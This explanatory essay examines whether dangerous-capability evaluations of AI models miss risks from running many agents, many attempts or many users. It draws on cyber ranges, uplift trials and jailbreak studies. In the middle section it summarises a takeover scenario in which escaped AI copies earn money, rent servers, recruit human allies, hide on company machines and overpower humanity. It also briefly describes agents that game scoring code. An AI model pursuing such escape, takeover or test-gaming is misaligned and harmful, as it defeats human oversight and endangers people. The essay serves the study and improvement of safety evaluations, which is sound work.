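# Do tests of dangerous AI capabilities miss the risk that comes from scale and persistence?

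## What do dangerous-capability tests measure, and what is said to be missing?

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding someone through work with a pathogen. The evaluators give the model a task, let it work, and score the result. In many recent tests the model runs as an agent, which means that software puts it in a loop with tools such as a command line, and it takes many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. An attempt is one run of one agent at one task. It ends when the agent succeeds, fails, or uses up its budget, which is the limit the evaluators set on time, money, steps or tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes).

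Dangerous-capability tests usually measure how well one agent does on one task, or how well one person does with help from an AI system. The complaint is that this misses the risk from scale and persistence. A well-funded attacker, or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, could run thousands of agents for weeks. The harm might then come from the total amount of work, even if no single attempt was impressive.

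Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which show what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which show what it is inclined to do. It lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (escaping its developer's computers, then earning money and renting others). *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, has a more practical definition. It calls a skill dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a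 credible path to harm, and significantly dangerous when more people can then do the harm, or can do it with more speed, scale, reliability or concealment. At least one definition therefore already includes scale, though test scores may not reflect it.

Developers test their own models, since nobody else has the same access to them. The two outside organisations that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British government's science and technology department, and METR, a non-profit that focuses on what models can do on their own. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wide release in 2023.

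Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to inform decisions about whether to continue a training run, whether and how to release a model, what to tell outsiders, and how much security the system needs. In an example protocol from 2024, METR proposed using a score to decide whether a company can safely hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), use the model internally, release it, or build a stronger one. Several developers now have capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they require stronger safeguards. A low score can therefore contribute to a decision to sell a model, so it would matter if the score missed something.

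### One success, or every time

The simplest score is the success rate per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the agent has to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI averaged five runs of up to 50 million tokens. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

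An average like this doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate is around one half, but on most of these tasks another try would not have changed the result.

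Programmers often need only one success, because they can run automatic checks on every candidate solution and keep the one that passes. For such cases *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Putting a measured success rate into that formula gives results that are too low on average, so the paper counts combinations instead. With *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded:

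$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* recorded attempts, drawn at random without putting any back, are all failures. For instance, Mythos Preview solved one of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, so its pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%, compared with 66% from the simple formula.

The opposite score, pass^k, is the chance that *all* of *k* attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it because a shop wants an assistant that handles the same refund correctly in every conversation. For the simulated network above, the chance that three runs drawn from the ten all succeed is 1/120, or under 1%. The same ten runs can therefore score 71%, 30% or under 1%, depending on the scoring rule.

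*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one try and at 25% on all eight of eight tries. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been $0.61^8$, or 2%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that this calculation holds only if attempts are independent. Even then, it fails for an average over tasks of unequal difficulty, because an agent that always succeeds at some tasks will succeed at those on all eight tries. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

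Whether pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) or pass^k (success in all k) better fits a harmful task depends on the consequences of failure. Pass@k is the better fit for someone guessing passwords on thousands of weakly protected accounts, who loses little by failing, while pass^k is better for an intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm. METR's protocol instead averages over runs. METR answers the objection that a 10% success rate might already be dangerous by arguing that its tasks were mostly routine steps. A model would have to complete dozens of them in sequence to gather resources and resist shutdown, and an agent that fails nine times in ten at each step will almost never finish. METR also objected to an "at least once" threshold because it is noisy and because a company could rerun the test until it liked the result. It made an exception for tasks like building a bioweapon,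 where one success among many parallel attempts is what matters. Its suite mostly lacked such tasks, but for them METR would have given the agent roughly ten times the budget and let it decide how to divide that between parallel efforts, retries and one long attempt.

### Steps and hours

A hacking puzzle tests one skill. To test whether an agent can combine many skills, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the agent must work its way through. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and the agent gets credit for each one it reaches. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, and finished the whole attack in 3 of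 10 attempts. A step count is useful because it shows progress long before any attack succeeds, but it is a poor measure of harm, since an agent that completes two thirds of the steps may never reach the data it was targeting.

AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, shows how quickly the easier ranges have stopped challenging new models. It has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

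Time horizon is the score that outsiders most often misread. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, notes how long they need, launches six independent runs of the agent on each task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simplified form, with *t* for the human time and *h* for the 50% horizon, the curve is

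$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the chance is 80%; with *β* = 1 it would be a quarter of *h*.

One of the main authors of the time-horizon measure, writing for METR (2026), describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a given success rate. It is not the time an agent can work unattended, and agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. He also asks readers to take the error bars seriously. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes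 is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because anyone could divide them among many workers. In a long task, each fix reveals a new problem and the earlier work matters. This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but it means that a model has the same time horizon whether its owner runs it once a month or a million times a day.

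### Two meanings of "best performance"

Evaluators often say that they want a model's best performance. This can mean the best of several tries (pass@k), or what the model does after good elicitation, which is the work evaluators put into tools, prompts and extra training to bring out what the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a case in which both elicitation and repetition raised a model's score. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. A team at Google then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages its work. This better elicitation raised the rate to 71% on a single attempt, and allowing several attempts raised it to 100%.

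Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because nobody can prove that better elicitation does not exist. That seems right, although a score can also be too high. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that got the right output by finding the answers or exploiting the scoring code. Even an accurate score does not measure volume. A perfectly elicited model with a success rate of 100% would get the same score whether it finished one task a day or ten thousand.

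### Throughput, persistence, coordination

Throughput is the number of attempts, or of completed tasks, that a set of agents produces per day or per dollar. Published reports sometimes include the figures needed to estimate it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run at 15.4 hours and 168 dollars. At that pace, a hundred agents working around the clock would finish about 150 runs a day for some 26,000 dollars. The success rate alone would not be enough to make this estimate. The estimate only scales up a median run on one small network that no human was defending, so it tells us little about attacks on a hundred different companies.

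Persistence is an agent's ability to keep making useful progress over a long run, despite failures and interruptions. The cyber ranges test part of this, because an agent on The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens and has to recover from dead ends. But the run stops at the token limit, and if performance is still improving at that point, the result doesn't show what the agent could do with another week. Time horizon, despite its name, measures task difficulty rather than persistence.

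Agents coordinate when they share findings or divide the work. METR's six runs at a task are independent by design, so what one run discovers does not reach the next. This is good statistical practice, but it rules out coordination, which might be what a group of agents does best. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this problem among the ways evaluation fails: evaluators assess components separately, but the behaviour that matters emerges from their combination.

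Throughput, persistence and coordination are worth distinguishing because each can occur without the others. A thousand agents that each write scam messages for an hour have high throughput but little persistence or coordination. A single agent that targets one bank for a month needs persistence. Two agents that split a program's code between them and compare notes are coordinating, but their throughput is too low to be a concern.

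Critics who talk about scale usually have a multiplication in mind:

$$\text{expected harmful successes} = \text{agents} \times \text{attempts per agent} \times \text{success rate per attempt}$$

A thousand agents making ten attempts each, with a success rate of 0.1%, would produce ten successes on average, the same as twenty attempts with a success rate of 50%. Most capability tests estimate only the success rate, and they estimate it badly when it is small. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand tries, about 99 out of 100 tests with ten runs each will show no successes.

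The formula is only a first approximation. Contrary to a common objection, it gives the correct expected number of successes even when attempts are correlated, because expected values still add. But correlation changes how likely the attacker is to succeed at all. Suppose that 0.1% is an average over many targets. Every target might give way about once in a thousand attempts, or one target in a thousand might always give way and the others never. In both cases, ten thousand attempts at one randomly chosen target have an expected ten successes. In the second case, however, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise breaks into the same place ten thousand times, which is hardly worse than breaking in once.

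The formula assumes that each success does separate and equal harm and that the success rate stays constant. Agents that learn from each other would raise the rate, while defenders who notice the first hundred attempts would lower it, as would running out of easy targets. The rate in the test also has to match the rate in the world, where a security team may be watching. Computing power and money limit the number of agents and attempts. Somebody, human or AI, also has to want the harm, which is a question for alignment evaluations.

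### Where the worry comes from

The number of systems was already a minor point in the 2023 table by Shevlane and colleagues. It appears under self-proliferation, where a model that has escaped might earn money, buy computing power and operate a large number of other AI systems. The table treats many copies as the result of a capability that evaluators should look for, not as a quantity to vary in a test. The paper's concept of extreme risk covers harms that are very large even relative to the scale of deployment, which on a plain reading excludes harm that grows only in proportion to use. Shevlane and colleagues did ask evaluators to study whole systems as well as bare models, and they listed factors beyond the AI system first among the limits of evaluation.

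Other evaluators have not addressed this gap either. METR's protocol lists, as one of its open questions, what a population of hundreds of thousands of roughly human-level agents might do once it had become hard to shut down. Barnett and Thiergart note that an attacker could find even a system below human level worth using if its automation made unprecedented attacks possible.

The best-known argument that AI systems could be dangerous because of their numbers predates all of these. It appears in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. Karnofsky considered whether AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity. He assumed for the sake of argument that they would turn on humanity and cooperate with each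 other, and set aside the question of why. He thought the danger did not depend on an AI so clever that it could out-plan everyone, the kind that earlier writers, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined.

Karnofsky starts from a single AI system that can do more or less anything a remote worker can, arriving around 2036. Training it takes far more computing than running it. His figures, based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, are $10^{30}$ operations for training and $10^{14}$ operations per second for running one copy. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. By Karnofsky's comparison, that is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times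 the American armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The copies then multiply. They do paid work and use the money to rent more hardware. They also research how to run AI more efficiently, so that the same hardware holds more of them. To survive an attempt to switch them off, they need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent property and servers, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. From there they could build up weapons and infiltrate other computers until they could overpower everybody else.

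The result of the division follows from its inputs, but those inputs are uncertain. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky called his use of the report a simplification, and said that its central estimates, which put the arrival later, would make the number larger. He admitted that the later steps are a sketch. For example, he answered the objection that people could unplug the servers by saying that a large population would probably find a way around it.

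The Cold Takes essay is a stronger but narrower criticism of capability tests than it may look. Its scenario includes everything the tests are said to omit, with hundreds of millions of copies each working for a year and acting together. But each copy is already as able as a skilled person at nearly all remote work. Karnofsky argued that enough copies make skill beyond the human level unnecessary. That leaves open how far numbers can make up for skill below the human level.

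## What do uplift studies tell us about harm across a whole population?

In Karnofsky's scenario, harm grows with the number of AI systems. Harm can also grow with the number of people who use one system, if an assistant with millions of users slightly raises each malicious user's chance of success. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Researchers measure it with an experiment like a drug trial. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, so that talent and experience should balance out. One group can use AI and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet, because researchers want to know what AI adds to a search engine. Everyone works on the same task for the same length of time, and the researchers count how many people in each group reach the endpoint, a result they defined in advance.

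Keeping AI away from the control group is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that search engines now include AI features, that participants can use a chatbot at home, and that people who know each other may share what they learned. All of this tends to make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

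*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory, found no significant effect of AI access on its main endpoint. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone and without instruction on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They could attempt each task any number of times. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

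The main endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI reached it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a success rate with AI anywhere from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The closest to significance was cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on that task and needed fewer attempts. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI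 help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

This is decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but poor evidence that they had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Developers have since released much stronger models. On the other hand, the researchers supplied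 the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so even the people who finished had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

The size of the effect depends a lot on which outcome a study measures. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a much larger effect. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. Writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out, so both results could be right.

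### An effect too small for any trial

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 people who attempt some harmful task succeeds with the internet alone, and that AI help raises this to 5 in 10,000. Researchers with 153 participants would almost certainly fail to detect the change. They could expect about 0.05 successes across both groups, so about 95 in 100 such studies would end with none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need roughly 30,000 people in each group. Yet if 100,000 people worldwide attempt the task, AI help raises the number of successes from 10 to 50.

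Even if no one in a small study succeeds, many people could succeed across a large population. If none of 77 people with AI succeeded, the true success rate could still be almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 100,000 people, that rate would mean nearly 4,000 successes.

But the same multiplication can also give a very small risk. If only 100 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.05, and most likely nobody would succeed with or without AI. The success rate is five times as high with AI help, however many people try. A trial cannot show how many people would try, because the researchers recruit the participants and pay them to try.

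### How many people would try?

The number of people who would attempt a biological attack may be tiny. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to convert trial results into estimates of risk for society. (Luca Righetti, then at the research organisation GovAI, is also a senior author of the laboratory trial.) He considered only individuals and very small groups who might try to cause an epidemic. His model starts with about 150,000 people who have doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. He estimates that about 0.3 per million of the first group, 0.03 per million of the second and 0.01 per million of the third would try in a given year.

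If those rates hold for everyone in each group, regardless of ability, between two and three people a year would try. With the invented success rates above, one attempt would succeed about every 4,000 years without AI and about every 750 years with it.

Righetti's own conclusion is more worrying than this, because he thinks more of the people who try could succeed, and because a single success could kill millions. He considered a scenario in which a trial showed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI could also help plan an attack. He estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. The higher figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report, and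 their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Hong's control group had a success rate of 6.6%. Raising that rate by ten percentage points would nearly triple the odds of success, but Hong's trial, the largest laboratory trial so far, would have failed to detect an effect of that size more than a quarter of the time. Righetti associates such a change with a roughly sevenfold increase in risk.

Two of Righetti's other assumptions cover factors that a fixed-length trial with paid participants leaves out. He assumed that AI would double the rate at which science graduates and the "others" try, since people may be more willing to start something that looks feasible. For persistence, he drew on a survey whose median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. (Hong's participants did better in eight weeks,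 but with a stocked laboratory and simplified tasks.) If most successes would come from people who keep going for six months or more, an eight-week trial ends too early to count them.

People disagree about how many would attempt a biological attack. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says there is so little terrorism because most people do not want to commit it. The few who do rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that one of them will eventually act if killing millions becomes easy. History supports Manheim, but the number of people who tried when success was nearly impossible is weak evidence of how many would try if it were easy. The uncertainty is much smaller for online fraud because many people already attempt it. A modest improvement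 in their success rate would therefore add many victims.

### One conversation at a time

In studies of persuasion, researchers have found a large effect, but its total consequences are still unclear. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win cash bonuses. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21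 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Much of this advantage seems to come from the volume of text within each conversation. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the models and shortened their replies to match the same debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. The models' advantage fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

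These effects are for one conversation, so the number of people reached could matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. Ordinary people in the study shifted opinion by 4.7 points compared with a neutral chat, and elite debaters shifted it by 8.3. If an AI model no better than the ordinary people talked to a million voters, it would cause nearly 60 times as much total movement in opinion as a team of debaters who talked to 10,000. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, which an operator with enough computing power could match in an afternoon.

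That comparison assumes that a million people would agree to talk. The participants were paid about £12 an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that 14 minutes of sustained engagement is hard to obtain outside a paid study. Platforms can also block automated accounts. More agents do not create more attention, so the audience's attention probably limits the effect of scale here.

The effects also fade. Most of the follow-up interviews took place about ten months after the conversation, and by then the shift caused by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. The fading matters less for influencing a vote next week than for changing a country's politics.

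Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make up for the fading. If each one left 1.9 points behind and these added up, seven conversations would produce a lasting shift as large as the original shift. They might add much less, since later conversations would repeat arguments the person had already heard. The study does not settle this, because people who came back within each experiment discussed a different issue each time. A study of scale would have to vary the number of conversations per person, measure opinion at several intervals, and find out how many people accept an invitation to talk without being paid.

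### Does a ratio capture scale?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to measure uplift routinely and in the same way. Their "harmful capability uplift" is a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A *U* of 1 means that AI adds nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least three groups: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The AI-only group shows whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) made comparisons of this kind for biology tasks done on a computer, and also included human experts. Vaccaro and colleagues also want samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and they use *U* = 5 as an example. In the earlier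 studies they reviewed, *U* ranged from 0.94 to 2.5 where they could give a figure, and some of those studies had only eight or ten people per group.

Not everyone agrees that sample size is the problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies and favours detailed description of how AI changes what people do. Such description can reveal which step holds people back, but it does not provide the success rate needed for an estimate like Righetti's, which multiplies that rate by a population.

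The ratio can include some effects of scale. Performance may be a speed, such as items per minute, so *U* can measure an increase in throughput. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend varying how much computing power a model uses and how much opportunity people have to learn through repeated use. They mention the potential for scale by name only in an appendix, as one of 18 features for judging whether a safe practice task resembles a dangerous one.

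*U* leaves out the number of people. It equals 5 when help raises success from 1 to 5 in 10,000, and also when help raises it from 10% to 50%. Among 100,000 people, the first increase adds 40 successes and the second adds 40,000. A lower ratio can also be worse. If help raises the success rate of 100,000 fraudsters from 10% to 20%, *U* is only 2, but there are 10,000 more successes.

The ratio is also unstable when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a wholly new capability. But if the true success rate without AI is 1 in 10,000, a control group of 76 people will have no successes 99% of the time. One lucky success in the AI group would then make *U* infinite.

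For a whole population, the growth in harmful successes is a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{people who try, with AI}}{\text{people who try, without AI}} \times \frac{\text{successes per person, with AI}}{\text{successes per person, without AI}}$$

A trial gives no information about the first ratio and usually captures only part of the second. An endpoint like Hong's counts each participant once, no matter how many more times that person could have succeeded. This is reasonable for a catastrophe that needs to happen only once. But it misses most of the harm from burglary or fraud, because a tool that halves the time per attempt could double the number of victims without changing anyone's success rate.

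### Time and volume in cyber trials

Some recent cyber studies record time as well as success. In the largest, AISI commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to test 157 people on hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that AI had mostly insignificant effects on whether people completed an entire attack. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

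Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. If that held for criminals, a novice could attempt more than twice as many attacks in a week. However, the differences in speed were not statistically significant, and AI may have changed who finished as well as how quickly, which would skew the comparison. The trial may also understate what a determined attacker could do, since half the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

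Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the early questions. They think it gave people some mix of basic skill and motivation to continue. This weakly supports Righetti's assumption that AI could increase the number of people who try.

The other studies with timings are too small to generalise from. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) recorded time and attempts for one novice with an AI security tool. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) was a pilot study in which eight doctoral students repaired vulnerable code, taking an average of 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without. Participants in these studies could not go on to attack new targets after a success, so the results can suggest an increase in throughput but do not measure one.

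### Agents without participants

An uplift trial studies a person using an AI assistant. Much of what limits the result comes from the person, who gets tired, misunderstands an answer or gives up. An AI agent depends much less on its user.

In RAND's second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. A person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours and a chatbot, and almost always failed the harder challenges. The agent used newer models, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better models from that of removing the person. Nobody was defending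 the target computers in either study.

The AI-only group that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would have captured this result, but only as another success rate. At 20 dollars for the whole set, somebody with 2,000 dollars could run it at least a hundred times. The number of attacks then depends on money and computing power, and hardly at all on how many people want to attack. If one person could start thousands of attempts, it would be wrong to multiply by Righetti's two or three attempts a year. In biology, though, somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

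Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had already made on a target, which saved time and money. This kind of coordination can't happen in a trial like Hong's, where each participant works alone, or in METR's runs, which are independent of each other.

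## How does the chance of success grow with the number of attempts?

When an agent can solve a whole set of hacking challenges for less than 20 dollars, an attacker can afford a lot of failures. The simplest way to work out what the extra attempts are worth is the formula behind pass@k, which assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that no attempt affects any other. All *N* attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

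$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose *p* is 0.1%. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. The expected number of successes after 1,000 attempts is one, but the chance of at least one is below 100% because some attackers will have two or three successes and others none.

For small *p* the result is very close to $1-e^{-Np}$, which depends only on the product of *N* and *p*. An agent with a tenth of the success rate can therefore make up for it by making ten times as many attempts. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that numbers can replace skill, and it relies heavily on both assumptions.

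### What a clean record rules out

When every attempt in a small test fails, the true success rate could still be well above zero, just as in a trial where none of 77 people succeed. To find the upper limit, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be near 3%, at 95% confidence, by a calculation known as the rule of three. At that rate, 1,000 further attempts would produce about 30 successes. After ten failures out of ten, the rate could be as high as 26%. In general, an agent that has failed *n* times in a row could still, at the same confidence level, have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next *n* attempts. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*,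 a reminder written for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who wanted doctors to stop treating an operation as safe because nothing had gone wrong yet.

The 3% is an upper limit, not a forecast, so the true rate might be 3%, one in a million or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that people who use such limits out of caution can make mistakes when they base further predictions on them, and recommends using whatever else is known about the event.

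The rule also shows how many test runs it would take to rule out a risk by repetition alone. Suppose evaluators want to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success. The success rate per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 100,000, so they would need roughly 300,000 test runs without a success, or 300 for every attempt the attacker might make. The median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost 168 dollars. At that price, the test would cost about 50 million dollars.

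### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested a language model on real software faults from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each, but when it had 250 attempts at each, at least one succeeded on 56%. The extra attempts took it past the best system of the time, which fixed 43% with a single attempt at each.

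But the simple formula predicts a far larger gain. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of being fixed at each attempt, five attempts would have fixed more than 56% of them, and 250 would have fixed nearly all. The formula fails because some faults are much harder to fix than others. If an agent has a 20% chance on half the tasks in a benchmark and no chance on the other half, its average success rate is 10%. Putting 10% into the formula gives 99.5% after 50 attempts, but the agent can never get past 50%.

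Brown and colleagues found that the improvement often followed a regular curve, a power law:

$$-\log(\text{average success rate after } k \text{ attempts}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

Once the agent has solved most of the tasks, the left-hand side is close to the share still unsolved. With *b* = 0.3, for example, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to halve that share. This slow decline is odd, because on any single task the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If *p* is 10%, every 22 extra attempts cut that chance by a factor of ten.

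Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The agent solves the easy tasks early, and the tasks that remain have lower and lower success rates. Each task still follows the exponential curve, but a small share with tiny success rates slows the average. They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests, where an attempt was a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get past a model's safety training). They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success rates has a particular shape near zero. The one exception, Llama 3 8B, fits this explanation. Attackers got past its refusals on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so no very hard requests remained, and average success rose faster than any power law.

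It is hard to tell from a short test whether a task is impossible or just very hard. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs per task between them and solved seven of the 83. The other 76 might be impossible for the agent, but a task with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs, and one with a 1% success rate has an 85% chance of going unsolved in 16. An attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly solve either one.

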